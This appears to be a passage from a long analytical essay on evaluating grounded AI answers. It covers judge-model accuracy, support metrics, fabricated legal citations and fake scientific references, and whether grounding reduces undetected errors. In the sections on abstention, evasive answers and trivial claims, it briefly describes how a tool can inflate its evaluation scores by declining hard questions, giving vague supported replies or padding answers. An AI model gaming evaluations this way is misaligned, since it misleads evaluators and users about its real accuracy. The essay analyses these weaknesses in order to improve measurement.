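Wu and colleagues found that about half of GPT-4o's medical answers were fully supported, although about 30% of its individual statements were not. If errors were independent, only about 3% of ten-statement answers would be fully supported at that rate. Shorter answers explain some of the difference. The older GPT-4 with search averaged 6.2 statements per answer, and 69% of its statements were supported. With independent errors, about 10% of answers of that length would be fully supported, but 54% were.

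Most of the remaining gap must come from failures clustering within answers. More than 20% of GPT-4's answers gave no sources, so every statement in them failed. Allowing for this raises the prediction to roughly 34%.

Evaluators also have to choose how to average scores across answers. Suppose one answer contains two claims, both supported, and another contains 18, of which nine are supported. Pooling the claims gives 11 of 20, or 55%. Averaging the two answers' scores gives 75%. The results differ because pooling gives long answers more weight, while averaging by answer gives every answer equal weight.

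Researchers trying to improve a model will learn more from claim-level scores because these reveal small improvements. People who act on a whole answer need to know how often answers contain at least one unsupported claim. Reporting both measures, along with the average number of claims per answer, also lets readers see how much errors cluster within the same answers.

### How accurate are the judges?

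A judge model can pass a claim that lacks support or flag one that has it. Its sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. If p is the true share of unsupported claims, the share that the judge flags is

observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

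p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of claims as unsupported. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a true unsupported rate of (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 67 lack support, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 supported claims, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms. The correction fixes the overall rate but cannot identify which flags are false.

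Actual judges can be much worse than this. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published rates imply that 68 of the responses contained something unsupported and 252 did not. The table shows the two judges they chose and an older one.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly flagged | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
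| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) | 75.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the earlier instructions | 10 of 68 (15%) | 3 of 252 (1%) | 80.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts matched the human ratings most often, although it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. A judge that passed every response would have matched 78.8% of the ratings. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of a judge when most responses are grounded. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing judges on macro-F1, which gives the grounded and ungrounded classes equal weight.

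With error rates like these, the correction can change a result greatly. If GPT-5 flagged 30% of a new model's responses, the estimated true rate would be 6.5%. If Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 30%, it would be 42%. If GPT-5 flagged less than 27%, the formula would give a negative rate.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on new answers as on the answers used to test it, and the FACTS results give a reason to doubt this. In the test, the two judges caught an average of 58% of ungrounded responses. At that rate, they would flag at most 58% of any model's responses, even if all were ungrounded, yet OpenAI's o4-mini failed on 70.7%. Evasive responses also count as failures, but in the first version they lowered scores by only 1–5 points. Either the judges were more likely to flag o4-mini's responses than those in the test, or the test's 68 ungrounded responses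 were too few to measure the judges' sensitivity well.

Judges also differ. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 75.1% of o1-mini's responses to the private prompts, while GPT-4o passed 51.3% of the same responses. Jacovi and colleagues also found that models rated their own responses 3.23 points higher on average, which is one reason they averaged three judges from three companies. The second version uses one judge from Google and one from OpenAI, so Anthropic's models no longer have a judge that might favour them. A bias of about three points could reverse the order of models with similar scores, but it would not explain large gaps.

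### Agreement between judges and people

TREC compared judge models with trained human assessors on a larger scale. In the 2024 track, GPT-4o and a NIST assessor rated each of 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage as full, partial or no support. They gave the same rating to 56% of the pairs, and Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published totals, is about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, giving "no support" to 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. Its ratings averaged 0.64 on the weighted scale, compared with 0.53 for theirs.

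When assessors on 14 other topics could see GPT-4o's rating before giving their own, agreement with it rose to 72%. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues suggest that people tended to accept the model's rating unless it was obviously wrong. Evaluations that show people a judge's labels before they give their own may therefore overstate how good the judge is.

The assessors were not always right either. The researchers gave 537 of the disputed pairs to another person, who agreed with GPT-4o on slightly more than half and with the original assessor on about a third. One disputed sentence said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The assessor marked it as unsupported, although the passage gave both ages. Assessors also marked some sentences as supported when the passage didn't contain the information, perhaps because they already knew the facts.

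This does not show that GPT-4o was more accurate overall, because one person reviewed only the disputed pairs and still disagreed with GPT-4o on nearly half of them. Llama 3.1 405B's ratings of these pairs were closer to GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.60 on the topics graded from scratch) than to either person's. AI judges from different companies can evidently make the same errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

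AI judges are better at ranking systems than at rating single answers. In the 2025 track, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B ranked systems on support in much the same order as the NIST assessors, but its scores for individual requests varied more. Upadhyay and colleagues also invited participants to predict the assessors' five-point ratings of passage relevance. The best entries matched only 30–34% of those ratings.

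Even when the ranking is right, the scores may be too high. NIST assessors checked by hand which essential facts 20 systems had included in their answers, and GPT-4.1 checked the same answers against the same facts. GPT-4.1 scored every system higher than the assessors did, with an average of 34% compared with their 25%. A company could use such a judge to choose between two tools, but could not rely on its scores to know how much a tool leaves out. TREC has started a project to compare judge models, and says there is little evidence that the ones its tracks now use are the best choices.

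There is less evidence on subtle misreadings. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o could confuse similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and could overlook unsupported information at the end of a sentence. Abbas and colleagues changed dates in the passages, and the checking software they tested had similar trouble with those changes. Such details matter in a legal exception or a dose.

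On legal and medical answers, the judge models used by Drozdov and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues agreed with the majority of human experts in 87–88% of cases, but neither figure separates subtle errors from obvious ones. FACTS Grounding excluded requests that needed expert knowledge or complex reasoning, and TREC used general web topics. A judge that misses a third to a half of ungrounded responses on such material would probably miss a larger share of reversed holdings and lost qualifiers.

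### What a high score can hide

These measures would not be sufficient even with a perfect judge. An answer of "eight weeks" that cites the replaced 2023 policy scores 100% for supported claims, citation recall and citation precision. Adding the 2026 policy to the evidence may not lower the score, because many checkers look for the one passage that best supports a claim. Dixit and Pandey's fact-checking verifier works largely this way, and its main deduction for a contradicting passage applies only if the contradiction scores higher than the support. To catch the error, an evaluator must either have a reference answer for a stated date or accept support only from documents in force on that date.

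**Omitted exceptions.** If section 9 of the leave policy excludes agency staff, an answer can omit this and still have support for every claim it makes. To measure omissions, an evaluator has to list what a good answer must contain. TREC does this with "nuggets", short facts drawn from the relevant documents and marked as vital or merely useful. Its strict score is the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully includes. The best system in 2025 scored 39% when graded by hand.

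TREC also reports the share of a request's parts that an answer addresses, and the same system reached 70%. A part counts as addressed if the answer fully includes at least one of its nuggets, so an answer could give the number of weeks, leave out the agency exception and still get full credit for parental leave. The strict score would show the omission only if the exception is on the list, and it won't be if neither the search nor the assessors found the document that contains it.

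**Abstention.** A reply such as "The policy has no rule on this" may contain no claim to check. If the evaluator counts such replies as fully supported, a tool can raise its score by declining difficult questions. TREC instead rates every sentence without a citation as unsupported, which penalizes a system for correctly saying that the documents have no answer.

An evasive answer can have a similar effect. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain the fall. Jacovi and colleagues disqualify such responses only if all three judges agree. In their test of the judges on 450 responses, each judge appears to have missed between 63% and 81% of the evasive ones, so many probably still pass.

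The effect of the denominator is clearest in another part of the FACTS suite, where models answer questions using web search. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly, declined 4.4% and got 11.8% wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 69.8% correctly, declined 22.2% and got 8.0% wrong. Gemini answered more of the full set correctly, but Claude was slightly more accurate on the questions it attempted (89.7% against 87.6%). Users might prefer Claude's lower error rate if they can easily look elsewhere for an answer, and Gemini's extra correct answers if they can't.

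Google combines the two shares into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, which covers a test of short factual questions, reports only the share of all questions answered correctly, because that is easier to interpret. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has also instructed models not to abstain. This makes models' knowledge easier to compare, but the test then cannot show whether a model declines when it should, which is essential for a tool that answers from a limited collection.

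**Long answers and trivial claims.** Suppose an answer makes four claims and one of them, the number of paid weeks, is unsupported. Its score is 75%. Adding six harmless sentences copied from the policy raises the score to 90%, but the employee still gets the wrong number. One of TREC's examples is a sentence saying that sport's effect on society involves athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. It was rated fully supported, although it only repeats the user's request. All-or-nothing scoring favors short answers instead, because every extra sentence is another chance to fail. It also penalizes a wrong date in a footnote as much as a wrong dose.

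**Source credibility.** Vykopal and colleagues measured the share of claims supported by any cited source, then the share supported by sources rated reliable. The share fell from 84.5% to 75.5% for GPT-5 and from 86.0% to 81.1% for Perplexity. Sources rated unreliable supported only 1.4% of GPT-5's claims, so most of the drop seems to come from unrated sources.

Rating publishers would add little in a curated collection, where every document may come from the same trusted publisher. The freight company's 2023 and 2026 policies, for example, are equally credible. Evaluators would do better to label each document with the dates, places and people it applies to, and to count support only from documents that fit the question.

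### What an evaluation should report

No single score covers all of this, but an evaluation that reports correctness, support, retrieval, abstention and severity can be informative. Each needs its own denominator. The table gives invented results for a test of the freight company's tool on 200 questions. The current files contain answers to 160 of them but not to the other 40.

| Result | Counted over | Example |
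|---|---|---|
| Correctness: right answers | answerable questions | 128 of 160 (80%) |
| Correctness: wrong answers | answers given | 30 of 158 (19%) |
| Support: supported claims | claims in the answers given | 750 of 790 (95%) |
| Support: fully supported answers | answers given | 134 of 158 (85%) |
| Retrieval: all needed passages reached the model | answerable questions | 136 of 160 (85%) |
| Abstention: correct | unanswerable questions | 30 of 40 (75%) |
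| Abstention: needless | answerable questions | 12 of 160 (7.5%) |
| Severity: serious errors | all questions | 6 of 200 (3%) |

The company could truthfully say that the documents support 95% of the tool's claims, although 19% of its answers are wrong. Only 24 answers contain an unsupported claim but 30 are wrong, so at least six wrong answers must be fully supported. These could include answers taken from an outdated policy. The six serious errors are 3% of all questions but 20% of the wrong answers, so a severity figure is of little use without its denominator.

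The evaluators should define a serious error before they see any answers. For the freight company, it might be one that would cost an employee money or lead the company to break the law. A hospital would need a definition based on harm to patients. Clinicians would have to apply it, because a judge model that finds an unsupported number may not be able to predict what would happen if someone acted on it.

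If a judge model graded the answers, the evaluators should also report its sensitivity and specificity. To measure these, people should grade answers from the same tool without seeing the judge's labels. A purely random sample is inefficient for this. If 5% of claims lack support, a sample of 200 will contain only about ten unsupported ones, and one more miss by the judge will change its estimated sensitivity by about ten percentage points. It is better to check a large share of the claims the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed, then weight each group by its actual size.

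## Which errors do reviewers catch?

A lawyer or nurse who uses the tool every day can't check every claim the way an evaluator can with a sample of 200 answers. The harm an error does therefore depends partly on which checks people make and how much work each check takes.

### Five checks, from quick to slow

A reviewer can ask five questions about a statement and its citation. The table puts them roughly in order of effort.

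| Question | How to answer it | Errors it can reveal | How far software can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up | Invented cases, papers and sections | Does most of the work if the database is complete |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | Search the text for the words | Invented and altered quotations | Does nearly all of the work if it has the full text |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the passage in context | Misreadings, wrong citations, lost qualifiers | Flags suspicious claims, with misses and false alarms |
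| Does it still apply? | Look for later changes and compare the facts | Overruled cases, replaced policies, the wrong patient group | Flags overruled or expired documents, but seldom settles whether the facts fit |
| Did the search miss a better source? | Research the question again | Retrieval errors, omitted exceptions | Runs another search, which may miss the same document |

Reviewers need different checks to catch the wrong answers to the leave question. A reviewer who looks for "section 4.7" will find that error at once, but has to read the cited passage to see that the sick-leave policy is the wrong source. Reviewers will miss the error in "eight weeks" until they check whether the 2023 policy is still in force. If the tool tells an agency worker "six weeks", only a reviewer who comes across the exclusion in section 9 will see the error.

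The order of these checks isn't strict. A lawyer may sensibly check a case's status before reading it, because a citator shows a red flag in seconds, while a court opinion can take an hour to read. A case without a flag may still not fit the client's facts.

Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, publishes similar advice. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) recommends using its free lookup tool to catch fake cases, a commercial citator for overturned ones, and "a careful read of the cited case" for misstated ones. The lookup tool compares citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it can't find. Hicks also warns of briefs that concede a point unnecessarily or drop a strong argument. These errors can occur even when every citation is sound, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice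 them.

### How much of this can software do?

In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested whether AI agents could check citations in legal briefs. They sorted the citation errors in real court filings into five types: nonexistent cases, case names that don't match the citation, wrong page numbers, inaccurate quotations and misrepresented holdings. A database lookup can reveal the first two, but detecting the others requires the text of the opinion, as their *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains.

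The lookup has to compare names as well as numbers. One model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* as 995 F.2d 348, meaning page 348 of volume 995 of a series of law reports. That citation exists, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 model-written statements of case holdings. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors. It caught 95.2% of the altered quotations, in which the researchers had replaced a word or two with synonyms, and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings. In an earlier set of results, it caught every nonexistent case and 97.1% of the mismatched names.

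Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch. GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of them, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A person without a subscription to a commercial database would have the same trouble.

The score for misrepresented holdings is surprisingly high for a check that requires legal reading. The test may have made this check easier than usual, because 258 of the 300 holdings written by models were wrong. An agent that flagged all 300 as wrong would have caught every error among them.

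GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Its recall of 84.4% and F1 score of 55.0% imply a precision of about 41%, so roughly six in ten warnings concerned citations without a planted error. A few of those warnings were still correct, as the agent found more than ten mistakes by the original lawyers, including a citation of *Vela v. City of Houston* to volume 216 instead of volume 276. But someone has to check every warning, and false alarms would probably make up a larger share of warnings in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors than the test did.

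### Real cases with false quotations

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit detailed how a lawyer filed a brief containing errors from a legal publisher's tool. John Farris was appealing his sentence, and his court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload case documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which drafted the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours, and prepared the reply brief in the same way.

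The main brief contained three quotations that do not appear in the sources it cited, though all three sources are real. It attributed one to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the others to *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*, two earlier decisions of the same court. The brief also said that in *Washington* the court had reversed a similar finding about the defendant's role, when the court had upheld it. It said that in *Anthony* the court had ruled for the defendant because nobody had shown that he directed or supervised anyone. But that defendant had conceded the point, and the court had ruled on a question of counting that had no bearing on Farris's appeal.

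Searching the three sources for the quoted words would have exposed every false quotation within minutes, and reading *Washington* would have exposed the reversed holding. Checking only that the cases existed would not have revealed any errors. The lawyer admitted not adequately verifying the draft. The judges first became suspicious because the brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", and they found the false quotations when they reviewed the substance.

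The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, appointed a replacement and referred the matter for possible discipline. Farris's appeal had to wait for new briefs. The opinion does not establish whether the text of *Washington* was in CoCounsel's input when it generated the draft, so the errors could have come from misstating *Washington* after retrieving it or from generating the draft without it.

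The Fifth Circuit had dealt with a similar brief two months earlier. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases", which are harder to recognize than fake cases. The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in one reply brief. For example, the brief said that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when it had affirmed the penalty.

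The lawyer in *Fletcher* blamed the false quotations on publicly available versions of the cases. The court checked the summaries of the cited cases on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the quotations there. The lawyer had also named Casetext and vLex as sources. The court noted that both are generative AI products but did not establish which product had written the quotations. It ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

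A lawyer who discovers a fabricated quotation or case can also make the error harder to find by removing the quotation marks or the fake citation, which a quick check could have caught, and keeping the false legal claim. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the fake cases disappeared from a filing but the legal claims resting on them stayed. The judge called this a coverup.

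### What courts notice

Elrod gave no figures for the shift from fake cases to false statements about real ones. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps the best-known database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of the year, and the fourth quarter had 117 by then. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think the total is large, "all things considered".

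Recent counts are still rising as older decisions come in. The database had 2,184 cases on October 10, according to Vaquill. About six weeks later it had 2,334, of which only 117 were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the 150 new cases were decided before October. The third quarter would still need another 86 cases to match the first, so part of the decline is probably real. Courts also take time to respond to a filing, so a quarter's decisions partly reflect briefs from earlier months.

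A real decline could mean that fewer errors reach the courts, or that more of the errors are of kinds that courts overlook. The headline of a November 2026 Texas Lawyer report, which Robert links to, suggests that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations.

Testing that idea would require a count of error types over time, but the available counts stop too early. In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, an individual data project, Burton found invented cases or citations in 91% of 342 US cases up to October 2025. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers incidents up to mid-December 2025, also ranks fabricated citations first, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations.

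A January 2026 version of Charlotin's database labels the errors in each decision. The table counts its 50 most recent decisions, dated January 9 to 23. Many of these decisions appear in more than one row.

| Type of error | Decisions, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated case or other material | 47 |
| Misrepresented case or other material | 17 |
| False quotation | 10 |
| Overturned case | 2 |

Forty-seven of the 50 decisions involved fabrication, so it had not become less common among recorded cases by January 2026, but most of the year's decline came later.

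The database includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so it can't show how common each error is in court filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* observes that courts tend to recognize the more obvious errors, such as fake cases and fake quotes from real ones. A fake case probably leads a judge to check the rest of the brief, which would explain why misrepresentations so often appear in the database alongside fabrications. A brief that states one holding backwards but cites no fake cases may never attract attention.

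Many courts also lack the time to check for AI errors. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, a federal judge in Texas says that one of the country's busiest courts has "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". Judges can also miss errors in their own work. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an entire opinion containing fabricated quotes and mischaracterized rulings.

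Most of the recorded cases provide little evidence about grounded tools. Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries in October 2026, and in 885 of them the person who filed the errors had no lawyer. Of the 587 entries that involved lawyers, only 117 name the AI tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis.

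Pfefferkorn's earlier analysis, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found a similar pattern in 114 cases involving US lawyers up to October 2025. Only 34 of the cases identified the tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of these, Westlaw's AI tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. About 90% of the law firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. These counts don't measure any product's error rate.

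### Fake references in science

Scientific publishing is a good place to test whether reviewers reliably catch fabrications, because papers list their references and these are easy to look up in large public indexes. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Their software searched for each cited title in two scholarly indexes, cleaned up the entries it couldn't match, searched again, and finally tried Google Scholar.

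Some real references always fail such a search, because the software misreads them or the indexes don't cover them. The researchers therefore used the rate of unmatched references before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated that papers in four collections contained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. By August of that year, hallucinated references made up 0.39% of all references on the preprint server arXiv, 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles.

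Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the hallucinated references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that later audits of conference papers found hallucinated references that several expert reviewers had failed to flag.

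Fabricated references are the easiest error to catch when someone looks them up, but arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists, and peer reviewers probably look up few of the references in a paper. These results therefore don't show that the fakes were hard to expose.

The exact scale is uncertain. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the audit with a study in *The Lancet*, which found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The rate that Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central equals about one fake reference for every seven papers, because the papers they sampled averaged 51 references each. Even if the fakes were concentrated in a few papers, that rate is hard to reconcile with one affected paper in 458. The *Lancet* study verified only references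 with a standard identifier, which many fake references may lack. This could explain part of the gap, though both studies found a steep rise.

Checking software can make real references look fabricated. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research could not be traced. A second audit in November put the rate of fabricated references at 0.14% (13 of 9,012). The software used in the first audit had garbled many identifiers when reading references from PDF files. Zhao and colleagues' baseline would remove such errors as long as they stayed equally common over time.

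İlter's improved program was still bad at identifying individual fabricated references. Its first pass marked 49 references as possible fabrications, but only five of them were fabricated, and it missed eight others. Most of the 13 fabricated references mixed details of real publications with invented ones. One gave the correct identifier for a paper on Self-Refine, a method in which a model revises its own answers, but listed invented authors and an altered title. Anyone who followed the identifier would have found a real paper and might have stopped checking.

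Published fake citations can also make later lookups less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar for works that exist only as references in other papers. Legal databases have had the same problem on a smaller scale. UNC Law Library describes how two of them removed the language of a fake case, and says publishers now have a process for invented authorities that courts cite in their opinions.

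### Do links lead people to check?

Grounded tools usually attach links to their answers, so their makers can argue that users can verify everything. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment that measured how often people took even the first step toward checking an answer. The 303 participants typed in ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the software cut to three sentences. Depending on the group, participants saw no citations, one or five, each shown only as a number. Moving the mouse over a number revealed a web address. Some participants got addresses from a web search for the answer's text, while others got random ones from earlier participants' questions.

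Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 hovered over one at least once. These figures overstate how much checking went on, because hovering showed participants the source's web address, which they could see without reading the source.

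Ding and colleagues also report that random citations raised trust compared with no citations, though less than relevant citations did. After they adjusted for participants' characteristics, citations added 0.39 points to trust, and making them random reduced that gain by 0.27 points.

The second figure is hard to explain. Participants who never moved the mouse over a number could not have known that their citations were random. If checked answers accounted for the whole difference, their ratings would have had to fall by nearly three points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about half a point below the average for cited answers. Much of the difference is therefore probably due to chance variation between the groups. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as independent, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are, so the 0.39-point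 gain is less certain than the paper suggests.

People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, though they may have checked because they already had doubts. The experiment measured trust, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether citations led anyone to accept a false answer. Participants also had nothing at stake. The rate of checking could be much higher than 9.8% among professionals such as lawyers, who can lose a fee or a client over a brief they sign.

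Links are still useful because without one, a reviewer has to find the document before reading it. That work is growing for people who use chatbots without documents. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT that had been the free default between 2023 and 2025. About 25% of citations were invented or mismatched in early versions. That rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. For someone who can't afford a legal database, a working link to the opinion may be the only practical way to read the case.

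A link to the exact passage saves even more time than a link to a whole document. If software copies quotations directly from the source, as Anthropic's citation feature does, the reader also doesn't have to compare the wording.

Citations save little time beyond that. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that accurate citations make verification simpler but do not replace it, because a correctly cited passage can itself be wrong or misleading without its context. For instance, a link to the replaced leave policy does not help the employee find the current one faster, and it may give them less reason to look.

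People may check citations more often when checking takes less effort, but the experiment offers only weak evidence of this. Of the participants who saw five citations, 58% moved the mouse over at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw only one. Every citation, though, took the same effort to check, and participants with five were more likely to touch one by accident. Lawyers who file false citations often say they lacked time, according to Liu and colleagues, and a quicker check might help them. However, Farris's lawyer spent six hours on the draft without searching the cited sources for three short quotations.

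## Does grounding reduce errors or move them?

People debating grounding often confuse three claims: that it lowers the total number of errors, that it changes the mix, and that it raises the number of errors that reviewers miss. Reviewers catch invented cases more easily than misread ones, so a tool can make fewer errors overall while just as many reach a court or a patient.

Counting errors on the same questions with and without documents can show whether grounding reduces the total. Showing that grounding changes the mix of errors also requires sorting them by type and reporting the number of each type as well as its share. Only a study in which people check the answers can show how many errors go undetected.

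### Counting the errors that get through

Let nᵢ be the number of errors of type i, and dᵢ the chance that a reviewer catches one of them. Then

undetected errors = Σ nᵢ(1 − dᵢ)

The table applies this to invented figures for 100 answers. "Source errors" are misreadings and wrong citations. They also occur in answers produced without documents, because a model can name a real case from memory and get its holding wrong.

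| Invented figures, per 100 answers | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 30 | 1 |
| Source errors | 13 | 16 |
| Total errors | 43 | 17 |
| Undetected, if checks catch 95% of fabrications and 40% of source errors | 9.3 | 9.65 |
| Undetected, if checks catch 95% of fabrications and 70% of source errors | 5.4 | 4.85 |

At the 40% rate, the undetected errors are 30 × 0.05 + 13 × 0.60 = 9.3 without documents and 1 × 0.05 + 16 × 0.60 = 9.65 with them. Grounding removes 26 of the 43 errors, yet slightly more get past the reviewer. At the 70% rate, undetected errors fall along with the total.

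To find where the balance tips, let F be the fall in fabrications and S the rise in source errors. If f and s are the chances that a reviewer catches each type, undetected errors fall when

F(1 − f) > S(1 − s)

In the example, F is 29 and S is 3. With f at 95%, the left side is 1.45, so reviewers have to catch more than about 52% of source errors for grounding to be the better option.

If source errors do not become more common, S is zero or negative, so undetected errors cannot rise as long as reviewers check as effectively as before. But if software catches every fabrication before anyone reads the answer, the left side is zero, so even a small rise in source errors is a net loss.

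The condition also assumes that grounding doesn't change reviewers' catch rates, and small changes in those rates can reverse the result. For example, if reviewers catch 40% of source errors without documents and links help them catch 43%, grounding reduces undetected errors, but if they start at 70% and fall to 66% because the answers look reliable, the benefit disappears.

### What a fair test needs

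A fair test would have the same model answer the same questions with and without documents. Graders who did not know which answers were grounded would find the errors and sort them by type. Other people would then review the answers in the time they would normally have, and the researchers would count the errors those reviewers missed.

The test also has to count abstentions, because a model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. If a grounded tool reduced errors in the same way, its users would have to look elsewhere for about half of their answers.

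Citation errors are hard to sort by type. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* classified citations that its software could not verify by how closely they resembled real titles. About 58% were probably real works that narrowly missed a match, 31% were corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% resembled nothing in the indexes. If a study counted all of these as fabrications, grounding would appear to have removed invented citations when it had mostly corrected garbled ones.

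How many errors reviewers catch depends on how they work. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined a system's answers about research papers. Only one noticed false citation information when reading without guidance, but eight identified it in a structured evaluation. Earlier in the project, one expert had noticed such an error because the expert's own name was wrong. A trial that gave reviewers a checklist would therefore find higher catch rates than most offices achieve.

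Comparisons between products usually can't isolate the effect of the documents, because the products also differ in other ways. The legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested hallucinated less than GPT-4, but they had different instructions and possibly different models. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) attributes the gap largely to how the tools work, then notes that ChatGPT with web search matched three newer legal products in the Vals AI test. The systems in that test also differed in model, search software and collection.

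### Law students with and without AI

One randomized trial comes close to measuring undetected errors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) had law students work with Vincent AI (which draws on vLex's legal database), with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), three groups rotated through the conditions, so each student did two of the six tasks with each tool and two without AI. Law professors graded the work, and the students reported how long it took.

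vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release that quotes the working paper, gives the number of hallucinations in the completed assignments: three with Vincent AI, four without AI and 11 with o1-preview. These are errors that students handed in after whatever checking they had done, so the counts are closer to undetected errors than a test of the software alone could be.

vLex advertised the result as fewer hallucinations than humans. But 127 students took part, which means about 250 assignments per condition if everyone finished, and the difference between three and four is negligible. The 2025 abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* describes the two numbers as roughly the same. The gap between the AI tools is uncertain too. If each of the 14 hallucinations had been equally likely to occur with either tool, a split at least as uneven as three to 11 would arise about 6% of the time.

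The trial cannot isolate the effect of grounding, because the two AI conditions differed in model as well as in access to legal documents. Vincent AI ran on GPT-4o, so separating the two effects would have required a group using GPT-4o alone. The trial was registered in December 2024, after the students had finished, and the registration did not list hallucinations as an outcome.

Other results give grounding only modest support. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), Vincent AI improved the quality of work by 8–15% on four of the six assignments and o1-preview by 10–28%, but there was mixed evidence that either tool improved accuracy. The clearest gain in accuracy came from o1-preview, on a task about a single document given to the students. This is a form of grounding without a search, and the gain suggests that the stronger model was better at reading.

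### The same models with and without search

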